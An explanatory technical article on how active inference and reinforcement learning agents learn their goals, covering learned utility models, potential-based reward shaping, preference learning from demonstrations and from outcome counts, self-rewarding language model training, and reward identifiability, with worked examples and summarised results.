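*Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (Noel, van Hoof and Millidge, 2021) describes an agent that learns its goal from reward without a list of possible goals. The agent starts with no goal and learns a utility model, a small neural network that scores how useful an observation is for gaining later reward. The rest of the agent is a learned world model and a planner. The planner samples several hundred action sequences, keeps the 70 best, and samples again around those. It scores each sequence by the free energy of the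 expected future, the variant of expected free energy without the ambiguity term.

The agent learns and uses the utility model in six steps.

1. It receives a reward $r_t$ between −1 (as bad as possible) and 1 (as good as possible) with each observation $y_t$.
2. It computes a target utility for the observations along its trajectory with Bellman's equation, which sets the utility of an observation to its own reward plus a discounted share of the utility of the next one: $U(y_t) = r_t + \gamma\,U(y_{t+1})$.
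3. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the network's outputs and these targets. The output function keeps every utility between −1 and 1.
4. It scales the size of the adjustment by the absolute value of the reward, so strong rewards change the network more than weak ones.
5. It repeats the adjustment, 15 times per reward in the experiments, so that information about the reward travels back to earlier observations.
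6. When it plans, it uses $1 - U(y)$ in place of the extrinsic term.

Suppose a trip has four observations: the start, the aisle, the corner and the dock. Only the dock gives a reward, which is 1, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.5. All utilities start at zero, each target uses the current estimate of the next observation's utility, and every adjustment reaches its target exactly.

| Pass | Start | Aisle | Corner | Dock |
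|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reward moves back one observation per pass. After the last pass, the planning costs $1-U$ are 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so a robot at the start has a reason to enter the aisle even if it looks only one step ahead. Noel and colleagues use a much weaker discount, 0.995. If it were applied as a constant, the utilities would be 0.985, 0.990, 0.995 and 1, which rise much more slowly toward the goal.

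Real adjustments don't reach their targets exactly. The learning rate is 0.1 before scaling. With a reward of 1, a single stored number that moved a tenth of the remaining distance to its target on each of 15 passes would cover 79% of the original distance. With a reward of 0.1, it would move a hundredth of the remaining distance each time and cover 14%.

When the reward is 0, the scaled learning rate is also 0 and the network doesn't change. So if a robot's only rewards are 1 and 0 and somebody moves the plate, its trips to the old location earn 0 and never lower that location's utility. A small negative reward for every step without charging would avoid this problem, because the wasted trips would then change the network.

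### What replacing the extrinsic term does

The sixth step relies on an approximation. The extrinsic term is a divergence that runs from 0, when preferences are perfectly fulfilled, to infinity. Noel and colleagues argue that $1-U$ is low and high in roughly the same places as this divergence, as long as the agent's predictions are not too far from its preferences. The best plan depends only on where the minimum is, so they use one in place of the other.

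The substitution implies a particular goal prior. Noel and colleagues fix the spread of the predicted observations, so the entropy inside the divergence is constant and only the log probability under the goal prior varies. If $1-U$ is $c$ times the divergence, the implied prior is approximately

$$\tilde p(y) \propto e^{U(y)/c}.$$

This is the softmax conversion from utilities to probabilities, with $1/c$ in place of $\beta$. Utilities lie between −1 and 1, so with $c = 1$ the best possible observation is only $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst, compared with a ratio of 2,981 in the written FrozenLake prior.

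The argument about minima is sound for the extrinsic term alone, but the agent also subtracts the information it expects to gain, so the best plan depends on the relative sizes of the two terms. A hand-written prior can give a disastrous observation a penalty of 20 nats. With $1-U$, the penalty is never more than 2, so a large enough expected information gain could outweigh it. This trade-off is worth checking before using the method on a robot that can do damage.

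### The mountain car experiments

Noel and colleagues tested the agent on mountain car, where the car has to back up the opposite slope before climbing to the goal. The agent observes its position and velocity and chooses a horizontal force. Each action lasts six simulation steps. The agent has 200 steps to reach the goal, and the fastest solution takes about 70. The researchers trained 30 agents of each type from random starting networks, which took about three minutes per agent on one processor core.

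Agents given a Gaussian prior centred on the goal state reached the goal in time with a planning horizon of 90 simulation steps, but failed with a horizon of 60. No 60-step plan reaches the summit, so the planner could only compare how close each plan came to it, and driving forwards looks best by that measure. Agents that learned a utility model converged on the optimal route with horizons well under 70 steps. Their model gave a poor score to being near the goal but moving too slowly to reach it, and a better score to positions further back on the swing.

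This is good evidence that a learned utility model can make up for a short planning horizon. It is weaker evidence that learned goals are better than written ones, because the written goal described only the summit. A designer who knew about the backward swing could have given the car a sequence of targets, like the waypoints that worked so well in the 3×3 grid, but learning from reward made that knowledge unnecessary.

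On average, the agents without a given goal also found the summit sooner in their first episode than agents with a given prior or agents that moved at random. The first group had no utilities to follow yet, so the intrinsic term drove them towards whatever they could not predict. Adding random noise to the position and velocity readings slowed learning only briefly.

Noel and colleagues then switched off each part of the score in turn. Agents still solved the task with the intrinsic term alone, because the summit is the rarest state in mountain car and an agent that looks for rare states will find it. Agents with the utility model alone almost never found the goal. When the researchers removed the intrinsic term after a short initial period, some agents had collected enough rewards to learn a good utility model and converged on the solution, while others learned a bad one and failed.

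The split shows how a learned goal depends on early experience. The agent's utilities guide its actions, its actions determine what it experiences next, and those experiences train the utilities. If the first few successes are too few or too unusual, the agent may not visit the places that would correct the error. The success of the intrinsic term on its own is harder to generalise from. In an office, for example, a robot looking for novelty might spend its time at the lift instead of the charging plate. Noel and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the exploration scales to more complex problems, and whether their way of learning the prior works for any problem.

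### One function for the goal and the route

Noel and colleagues describe a learned prior as an approximate density map of the rewarding trajectories. This explains why it works with a short horizon, but it also means that the utility model represents more than what the agent should bring about. In the docking example, nobody wants the robot to be in the corner, but the corner has a utility of 0.5 because the dock is one step away. Its utility therefore depends on the floor plan as well as the goal.

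The combination causes no trouble until the floor plan changes. Suppose chairs now block the way from the corner to the dock, and the only other route goes through the kitchen and takes four steps. The robot adds the chairs to its world model after bumping into them once. But the aisle and the corner still have utilities of 0.25 and 0.5, and the kitchen has a utility near 0 because the robot has never been there. With a horizon of three steps, going to the corner and waiting there gives a total of 1.25, while starting out through the kitchen gives a total near 0. The robot therefore drives to the chairs and stops. A robot with a goal prior on the dock and a horizon of four steps would find the kitchen route as soon as the chairs were in its world model.

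A stronger engine would cause a milder version of the same problem in mountain car. The car could drive straight to the summit, but the utilities would still favour the backward swing. An agent with a short horizon would probably keep swinging backward until new experience changed the utilities. Noel and colleagues kept the hill and the engine the same throughout, so their experiments don't show how quickly an agent would adapt.

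Utilities also depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning, because the backup follows the trajectory the agent took, good or bad. If the robot once went from the aisle to the dock in two steps and once took six, the targets for the aisle are 0.25 and 0.016, and a network trained equally on both settles near 0.13. Better trips will raise the estimate later, but until then a good position can have a low score because the robot took a long route from it.

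A designer can separate the goal from the route by having the agent learn two functions. A reward model predicts the immediate reward for each observation, which in the docking example is 0, 0, 0 and 1 with or without the chairs. The agent then computes utilities from the reward model and its current world model, and recomputes them when the world model changes. Free Energy Projective Simulation takes a similar approach, inferring its preferences for earlier steps from the world model. A blocked aisle no longer corrupts the goal, although recomputing the utilities takes time and the results are only as good as the world model.

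Another option is to extend the planning horizon so the agent has less need for a stored route. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) does this for a physical robot. The designer supplies a preferred observation as the goal. One network compresses a sequence of actions into a single abstract action, and another predicts the slowly changing part of the robot's situation several steps ahead. The planner can therefore look far ahead without scoring every possible sequence of small movements. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) likewise expresses the goal as a distribution over desired states instead of a reward function. Recent work has therefore not settled on learned utilities for representing goals, even in hard tasks.

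### Does the shaping theorem cover this method?

Noel and colleagues present their utility model as a form of reward shaping that preserves the optimal policy, the best rule for choosing actions. They cite a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that identifies which extra rewards a designer can add without changing that policy.

Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to its ordinary reward the amount

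$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Any other form of added reward can make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof is short. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

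The second part depends only on where the agent started, and the first part approaches zero as the run gets longer if the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent therefore cannot collect extra reward from the hints in the long run, whatever actions it chooses. Klassen (2016) shows in a talk on the paper that the long-run value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

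In Klassen's example, a bicycle should ride to a goal on its right, and each move has a reward of $-1$. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move to the right has the same fault as Knox's bonus for moves towards the goal, since moving right and back again earns $2 - 1 = 1$. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a move right still adds 3, but a move left subtracts 3. The round trip then earns $-2$, the same as without any bonus.

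Klassen also notes that the best potential is the optimal value function, the highest expected total discounted reward obtainable from each state, because it makes the remaining learning problem easy. A utility model estimates roughly this function, so it is a sensible choice of potential. However, the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* applies only to adding the change in potential to the original reward. The planner of Noel and colleagues instead adds up $1 - U$ at every step of the plan, which amounts to rewarding the agent with the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* treats these as two different methods, one that rewards improvement in the potential and one that rewards its current value.

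For docking, the difference may not matter. Suppose the world is predictable, the robot stays on the plate once it gets there, and the utilities are exactly the discount raised to the number of steps remaining. The fastest route then has the highest possible utility at every step, so it also has the highest sum. Mountain car is close to this case, which probably helps explain why the method worked.

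It fails for a robot that has to make one delivery after another. Suppose its trips have the same four utilities as before. The robot gets the reward of 1 for handing over a parcel and is then back at the start with a new one. It is now at the corner, one step from the customer, and plans four steps ahead.

| Plan | Utilities along the plan | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver now and begin the next trip | 1, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.875 |
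| Wait three steps, then deliver | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.5 |

Waiting has the higher utility, so the robot waits one step and plans again. The comparison comes out the same every time, so the robot never delivers the parcel. Recomputing the utilities for an endless round of deliveries raises them slightly, but waiting is still higher, at 2.67 to 2.

The fix is to add up the discounted actual rewards along the plan and use the utility only for the last observation. A potential-based reward reduces to the same score after the cancellation, apart from a constant. Delivering now scores $1 + 0.125 \times 0.5 = 1.06$, and waiting scores $0.125 \times 1 = 0.125$. However, the theorem covers only reward. An agent that also values information can give up some reward to get it, and no choice of potential restores the guarantee.

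The theorem also doesn't guarantee that hints will speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the ordinary rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. They improve the benefit by adding a constant to every potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 10 to every potential lowers each shaping reward by 0.1. The best policy is unchanged, but an agent whose estimates start at zero will now rate the actions it has tried slightly below those it hasn't, so it explores differently.

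### From two numbers to camera images

In mountain car, the agent observes only two numbers. With camera images, it has to learn what it is looking at while it learns what to aim for, and reward and information become harder to balance.

In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues tested this balance on dSprites, a task with images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The agent should move squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward depends on how close the shape is to its correct corner, and is zero in the middle. An agent that hasn't crossed the edge after 50 actions receives a reward of −1.

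The researchers built two agents that were identical except for one term. Both used Bellman's equation to learn to predict the long-run value of each action, but one based that value only on reward and the other on expected free energy. After 500,000 training steps, the reward-maximising agent scored 0.99 and the other −0.02. The second agent had learned to choose "down" almost every time, which gave it an average reward of about zero because the shape was equally likely to be on the correct or the wrong side. Always choosing any other action would have brought the −1 penalty.

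In another test, agents maximised reward alone for 200,000 steps, and then the researchers added the information term at a fraction of its full weight. Even 1% of the full weight cut the reward drastically.

This result does not necessarily contradict the mountain car result, where agents needed the information term to find the goal at all, because the two experiments use different terms. In mountain car, Noel and colleagues reward plans expected to change the agent's beliefs. The term in dSprites measures the difference between the state the agent predicted and the state it inferred after seeing the next image, and the agent tries to minimise this difference. It can do so by repeating one action until it predicts the results very well. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the term for agents of this kind is still an open question. The reward-maximising agent explored by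 taking random actions some of the time, which is enough in a task where even random play often produces a reward.

Weighting reward more heavily narrowed the gap between the two agents' scores. When the researchers multiplied reward by 1,000 and gave both agents a larger network for predicting scores, the reward-maximising agent scored 1.00 and the expected free energy agent 0.94. With the original network, the scores were 0.76 and 0.56, because the smaller network was poor at predicting such large numbers. A designer who learns a goal from reward therefore still has to set its strength, as with a written prior, and on images a poor setting can make the agent fail the task entirely.

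*R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies learned preferences to simulated robot arms whose only input is camera images and which receive a reward only for success. Its preference model uses the current situation to predict the state the agent should be in next, rather than scoring observations. Another network can turn this prediction into an image of the goal for that moment.

To train the model, the researchers sort episodes into successes and failures and give each step a weight. In a successful episode, the weight is highest at the goal and shrinks towards the start, much like the utilities in the docking example. In a failed episode, the weights are negative, and most negative at the end. Training moves the model's predictions towards states with positive weights and away from states with negative ones. This agent can therefore learn from failures, whereas the utility model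 learns nothing from a trip whose rewards are all zero. The agent's final score is the reward plus the similarity between predicted and preferred states, so reward also guides its behaviour directly.

Nguyen and colleagues compared R-AIF with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning agent that also learns a world model, on 16 tasks with four training runs each. R-AIF had the higher success rate on nine tasks, and the two tied on the other seven. A selection of the success rates shows how much the gap varied:

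| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, from images | 100% | 90% |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 100% |
| Pulling a lever | 100% | 70% |
| Pushing an object to a target | 60% | 10% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 10% | 0% |
| Opening a door (robosuite simulator) | 100% | 0% |
| Lifting a block (robosuite simulator) | 40% | 0% |

Some of these differences are uncertain because there were only four runs. DreamerV3's rate for the lever had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as did R-AIF's for lifting the block. On four of the tasks that both agents solved every time, including the button, DreamerV3 earned slightly more reward, which means it finished sooner.

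Besides reward, R-AIF also learned from recordings of an expert succeeding at the task, with about 22 episodes for mountain car, six for the Meta-World tasks such as the button and the lever, and 40 for the two robosuite tasks. These recordings may account for much of the robosuite result. DreamerV3 averaged a reward of 0.0 there, so it had practically no successes to learn from, while R-AIF had 40 before it began. Because the comparison is between complete agents, it can't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the preference model. *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos, 2024) uses no reward and trains a preference network on examples of how the scene should look at the end.

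## Learning the goal from demonstrations or from the agent's own behaviour

An agent can't learn from reward until it receives some. A docking robot that gets a reward of 1 only when charging current flows may roam a large building for days without getting it. A utility model learned from reward, like the one for mountain car, doesn't change on trips where the reward is 0. In some settings, nobody can supply a reward.

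An agent can learn its goal from recordings of somebody doing the task, by learning to prefer what the demonstrator observed. This assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing the intended objective and performed the task well, and that the agent can recognise the same situations. The agent can also learn from its own history to prefer whatever it has observed most often. This requires no expert, but it assumes that what usually happens to the agent is what the designer wants.

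### Fitting a preference to an expert's observations

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, start from the fact that expected free energy adds up over time steps. The cost of a plan is the cost of its next step plus the cost of everything after it, which is the same structure as Bellman's equation. The negative of the one-step cost can therefore serve as a reward, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. When an agent in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$ and then observes $o_{t+1}$, this reward is

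$$R_t = \underbrace{\ln \tilde p(o_{t+1})}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)}}_{\text{information}}.$$

The preference term is the log probability of the new observation under the goal prior. The information term compares the agent's estimate of its state after the observation, $q$, with its prediction beforehand, $p$. It is large when the agent learns something from the observation that its world model had not predicted.

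The goal prior $\tilde p$ comes from the expert, in three steps.

1. Record the expert's observations and cut the recordings into pairs, each with one observation and the next. Shin and colleagues used 5,000 pairs. The pairs don't include the expert's actions.
2. Train a neural network to predict the second observation of each pair from the first. The probability it gives, $p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$, becomes the goal prior.
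3. Let the agent act, compute $R_t$ at every step, and use Q-learning to estimate the long-run total for each action. The agent learns its world model at the same time.

The prior depends on the current observation, so what it favours can change from place to place. In mountain car, the agent learns from the expert to prefer backing away from the summit when it is at the bottom of the valley. A fixed prior that favours the summit discourages this move.

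Shin and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). They plotted the environment's ordinary reward, averaged over 50 runs. In mountain car, agents with a hand-written preference for the goal position learned very little, while agents with the expert's preference learned the task. In CartPole, agents with the hand-written preference also learned the task, but more slowly than those with the expert's. The researchers didn't run that comparison in Acrobot because they found it unclear what preference to write.

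They also compared the method with two older ways of learning from experts. Behavioural cloning trains an agent to repeat the expert's action in each situation. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

| Task | Against behavioural cloning | Against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | About equal | Better, in far fewer episodes |
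| CartPole | Worse | Better, in far fewer episodes |
| Acrobot | Similar | Maximum entropy failed to learn |

The comparison with maximum entropy is partly unfair, since the original algorithm needs a grid of discrete states whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cloning is the stronger baseline, and the learned preference never beat it. The learned preference has the advantage of needing only observations, so it could use a video of a person, whereas cloning would need the commands sent to the motors.

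The information term made no significant difference, although agents without it learned faster at first in CartPole. Shin and colleagues suspect that the term is unstable while the world model is still poor. Adding the expert's recordings to the agent's own training data helped in Mountain Car and Acrobot, where the agent would otherwise rarely see the later stages of the task.

The experts were reinforcement learning agents from a public collection of trained models. Someone had already written a reward for each task, and that reward indirectly influenced what the method's agent learned, even though the agent never received it.

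### Copying habits along with goals

The logarithms of the pair probabilities in the preference term add up along a route, so an agent that maximises this term looks for the route that the fitted model makes most probable. But a real demonstrator's most probable behaviour includes pauses and detours unrelated to the goal.

Suppose a person demonstrating the trip to the charging plate waits at a door for 60 time steps until somebody opens it. In the recording, "at the door" leads to "at the door" 59 times and to "through the door" once. The preference term therefore gives the robot a penalty of $\ln(60/59)$, or 0.017 nats, for each further step of waiting, and $\ln 60$, or 4.1 nats, for going through. If the robot discounts later penalties by 0.99 per step, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 1.7 nats. A robot choosing by the preference term alone would therefore stay at the door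 even when it is open.

A model that also took as input how long the robot had waited, or whether the door was open, would avoid this problem. But a pair of observations doesn't record why the demonstrator acted. Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and Shin and colleagues write that their reward fixes this. Their reward gives a single answer because it defines the goal as doing what the expert usually did next, but several goals may still fit the recording.

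### Five demonstrations and a sparse reward

Errors also compound when an agent only copies an expert. A small mistake takes the agent somewhere the expert never went, where its next guess is worse. This happens sooner with few demonstrations. In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) address this problem with an agent called MYOE ("master your own expertise"), which gets five demonstrations per task.

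MYOE learns two linked models. One predicts what will happen after a given action, and the other predicts what should happen next on a successful run. A mask multiplies the second model's training error by 1 for time steps in successful runs and by 0 for all others, so failed runs contribute nothing. The successful runs include the five demonstrations and any later successes of the agent's own, so the agent increasingly imitates itself as it improves.

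Since there may be several good routes to a goal, the preference model keeps a mixture of predictions and weights them according to the current goal, which the designer can supply as an image or an instruction. To choose actions, the agent imagines a predicted trajectory and a preferred one side by side and estimates the task reward for each state. Call these estimates $r^o$ for the predicted state and $r^p$ for the preferred state. The agent's score for a step is

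$$R = r^{o} - (r^{p} - r^{o}) + \alpha H,$$

where the part in brackets is the preference regret. $H$ is the entropy of the predicted state, which encourages exploration, and its weight $\alpha$ is only about 0.0003.

Suppose the preferred state has an estimated reward of 0.8. An action that leads to a state with an estimated reward of 0.3 scores $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, and one that leads to a state with an estimated reward of 0.9 scores $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$. The agent therefore scores higher by doing better than a clumsy expert, which Nguyen and colleagues give as a reason to prefer regret over plain copying.

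However, the regret compares only rewards, not states. The two actions differ by 0.6 in estimated reward and by 1.2 in score, so to the extent that the preferred trajectory doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the regret term only doubles the weight on reward. The demonstrations must then influence behaviour mostly in other ways. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives the preferred state as an input, and a separate training term penalises departures from the expert's recorded actions.

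The researchers compared MYOE with six other agents on 32 simulated robot tasks. All the agents had the same five demonstrations and a million training steps. To make small errors compound, the researchers added noise or moved the goal between episodes. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over four runs. The second column is DreamerV3 with behavioural cloning added, and the third is the strongest of three agents that only imitate the demonstrations and their own successes.

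| Simulated task | MYOE | DreamerV3 with cloning | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 32 | 88% | 52% | 44% |
| Lifting a block | 100% | 62% | 70% |
| Unplugging a peg | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Microwave | 75% | 67% | 49% |
| Reaching a point | 36% | 2% | 20% |
| Inserting a peg | 8% | 0% | 1% |

MYOE had or tied for the highest success rate on every task. Two agents built on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 7% and 10%.

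Results on physical robots were closer. After 125 training episodes, MYOE picked up a block 89% of the time, compared with 78% to 81% for three competing methods. The demonstrator had deliberately shaken the arm before picking up the block, so this is decent evidence that MYOE tolerates poor demonstrations. On a reaching task with a different arm, MYOE succeeded 34% of the time and PPO with cloning 29%, each with a standard deviation of 11 points, so the difference could easily be chance. As with R-AIF, we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain comes from the new component, which here is the regret term.

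MYOE also still needs a reward, although five demonstrations make a sparse one usable. The estimates $r^o$ and $r^p$ come from a reward model trained on the task's sparse reward, and the mask requires someone or something to decide which runs succeeded.

### Counting what happens

An agent without an expert can still form preferences by counting the outcomes it observes. Active inference agents do this with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. In practice, the agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds 1 whenever it observes that outcome. The goal prior then gives each outcome a probability equal to its count divided by the total.

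Suppose an agent on a frozen lake can reach the goal, fall into a hole or stand on plain ice. The count for each outcome starts at 1, so each has a probability of 1/3. If the agent then records five falls and nothing else, the hole's count rises to 6 and the other two stay at 1. The hole now has a probability of 6/8, and the goal 1/8. The agent's planner works the same way as before, but it now plans to fall into the hole.

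When used to learn a goal, this rule turns a record of past outcomes into a target, whether or not those outcomes were good. The same rule is a sensible way to learn a world model, where a count of past falls helps to predict future ones.

Sajid and colleagues tried this in their 3×3 FrozenLake after removing the written preferences. Agents that could learn how the lake works, but not preferences, explored efficiently and kept finding new routes. Agents that could also learn preferences settled on one outcome. Some reached the hole first and, because they couldn't leave it, repeatedly observed themselves there and came to prefer it. Others kept finding the Frisbee that marks the goal and came to prefer that.

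When agents had to learn both the lake and their preferences, they mainly explored at first, because every unvisited square offered information. As the squares became familiar, the learned preference guided their behaviour instead, and after five trials the agent went straight to the hole. The agents kept separate counts for each time step, so they learned to cross plain ice for three steps and be in the hole on the fourth. It isn't clear how often this happened in the ten runs. In describing the result, the paper refers to holes in one passage and goal squares in another.

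A simplified model shows how much the agent's preference depends on luck. Suppose the agent heads for the goal or the hole with probabilities proportional to its counts for each, which both start at 1. The usual rule for turning plan scores into choices reduces to exactly this if every plan has a certain outcome and nothing else affects the score. In the first episode, the agent is equally likely to choose either. After one fall, it chooses the hole with probability 2/3, and after five falls in a row, with probability 6/7. Over ten episodes, every total from no falls to ten falls is equally likely, at 1 in 11. Many agents therefore end up with a strong preference that carries no information about what anybody wanted.

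### Is the hole-seeking agent a success?

Sajid and colleagues hold that the purpose of an active inference agent is to keep a coherent character and persist over time. They count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it. By this definition, the hole-seeking agent succeeds. They acknowledge that ulterior motives are clearly undesirable if the problem is to maximise a reward specified in advance. The experiment is reasonable as a model of how an animal acquires habits, including bad ones.

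For a designer who wanted the Frisbee, an agent that walks into the hole every time is a failure. It scores 0 by the paper's own measure and does worse than agents with no preferences, which reach the goal almost half the time.

Only the designer's verdict can distinguish an agent that seeks holes from one that seeks Frisbees, because both agents are equally consistent. An engineer therefore can't use consistency to measure whether the goal is right, although it may be useful for checking that learning has finished.

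### Settling down and exploring

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended the counting method to agents that see images. Its agent, Pepper, learns a world model and then freezes it. Pepper then alternates between acting for an episode and adding the episode's states to its counts. Because the world model is frozen, any change in behaviour comes from the changing preferences.

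Ten agents each ran for 50 episodes of 50 steps on a larger frozen lake. The researchers varied how often the map changed, and measured exploration by how far the path in one episode was from the paths in others.

| How often the map changed | What agents with learned state preferences did |
|---|---|
| Never | Stayed in a small patch |
| Every 20 steps | Explored the most, on long paths |
| Every step | Went directly to one of two favourite places |

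In a static world, the agent keeps seeing the same states, so its counts concentrate on them and it stays where it is. Moderate change keeps bringing new states, which spread the counts out, so the agent still explores. When the map changes at every step, the agent ignores the map and heads for whichever favourite place is nearer. This is convenient because nobody has to set an exploration rate, but it also makes the amount of exploration depend on how fast the surroundings change.

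The agents settled on arbitrary preferences. In a simulated 3D room with red and green floor tiles, they came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, which were common and easy to predict. An agent that started beside a wall didn't move. On the frozen lake, agents that counted types of tile instead of states mostly ended up favouring the neutral tiles, which covered most of the map.

The docking robot would have the same trouble. If it makes 500 observations in a shift and 10 of them are on the charging plate, counts that start at 1 end at 491 for the floor and 11 for the plate, so the robot learns to prefer staying off the plate by 3.8 nats.

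Sajid and colleagues also tested agents that discarded their old counts every five episodes. These agents kept exploring whether or not the map changed, and could drop one favourite state for another. Forgetting prevents a preference formed by early accident from becoming permanent, but the next favourite is just as arbitrary. The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a designer who removes the reward gives up the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper for autonomous vehicles unless somebody establishes precise preferences under supervision.

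### Language models that grade themselves

Researchers have tested the same idea at a much larger scale with large language models. In one common method, a model answers a question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label without being checked, and training rewards the answers that match it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

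Yet the method often helps, at least for a while. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself all make it favour more strongly the answers it already favours. Performance rose and then collapsed under every such method they tried, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models improved with rewards they produced themselves in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, while Llama models without such training did not.

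Counting fails badly on FrozenLake because the agent starts with equal counts and its early experience reflects only where it happened to walk. A model that has read a lot of mathematics, by contrast, is right more often than chance, so its majority answer carries some information about the truth. It is still unclear exactly when a model can do without outside labels, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Newer methods discard votes that look unreliable, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In experiments by He and colleagues, models improved more steadily when they checked their answers by a separate procedure, in tasks where checking is easier than solving.

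### Adding an outside standard

An agent whose preferences form from experience alone will probably become confident and predictable, but neither is evidence that it has the right goal. Its preferences will favour whatever is frequent, easy to predict or hard to leave. A designer can guess what that will be by asking where the agent would spend its time if it had no goal.

A very small amount of outside information changes the result. MYOE also learns from its own behaviour, but its mask excludes failed runs. Suppose the frozen-lake agent uses the same mask, updating its counts only after episodes that reach the goal, and counts only how each episode ends. Five falls then add nothing, while a single success raises the goal's count to 2, which gives the goal a probability of 2/4 and the hole 1/4. The mask needs only one bit per episode, but somebody has to decide which episodes succeeded,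 so the agent is learning from reward again.

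## Choosing rewards that single out the intended goal

An agent can predict every reward in its training data and still have the wrong goal. The docking robot's training rewards were all correct, but they fit both "be on the plate" and "be in the north corner", because the plate never left that corner.

### The odds between two goals

Bayes' rule shows how much each run helps to tell the two goals apart. The odds between the goals after a reward $r$ are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio that compares how probable $r$ is under each goal:

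$$\frac{P(\text{plate}\mid r)}{P(\text{corner}\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid\text{plate})}{P(r\mid\text{corner})}\times\frac{P(\text{plate})}{P(\text{corner})}.$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and the reward is correct 90% of the time. When the robot docks in the north corner, a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.9 under either goal. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after twenty successful dockings, or after two thousand.

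Somebody moves the plate to the south wall, and the robot docks there and receives a 1. If the goal is the plate, the probability of this reward was 0.9. If the goal is the corner, the correct reward was 0, and the probability of getting a 1 by mistake was 0.1. This result changes the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the plate, and a second 1 would make them 81 to 1. The test is worth repeating because one time in ten the reward is wrong and favours the wrong goal. Repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent, since a sensor that always fails at the south wall would mislead the robot every time.

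A trip to the empty north corner is just as informative, because a reward of 0 there is nine times as probable under the plate goal as under the other. But a robot that stops in the aisle should get a 0 under both goals, so it learns nothing about which is right. Moving the plate therefore helps only if the robot goes somewhere the two goals predict different rewards.

### What each kind of data leaves open

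The two docking goals are an example of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the data no matter how much there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function are undetectable from each kind of data, given unlimited data from one fixed environment. Several of these changes add potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged.

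| What the learner sees | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The exact total reward of every possible run | Potential-based additions, if the potential is zero at every starting point |
| An expert who errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Any potential-based addition, and any change that keeps each action's average reward the same |
| A perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
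| Noisy choices between pairs of whole runs | Potential-based additions, if the potential is the same at every starting point |
| Error-free rankings of whole runs | The same additions, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, and possibly more |

None of these sources determines the rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment. For example, if no action in the training room moves the plate, even knowing the exact total reward for every possible run would not determine the reward for "docked by the south wall".

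The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that most data sources meet this condition if the agent will plan in the environment where it learned. Error-free rankings don't, because they give only the order of outcomes. For example, ranking arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, doesn't determine how much risk of a crash a car should accept.

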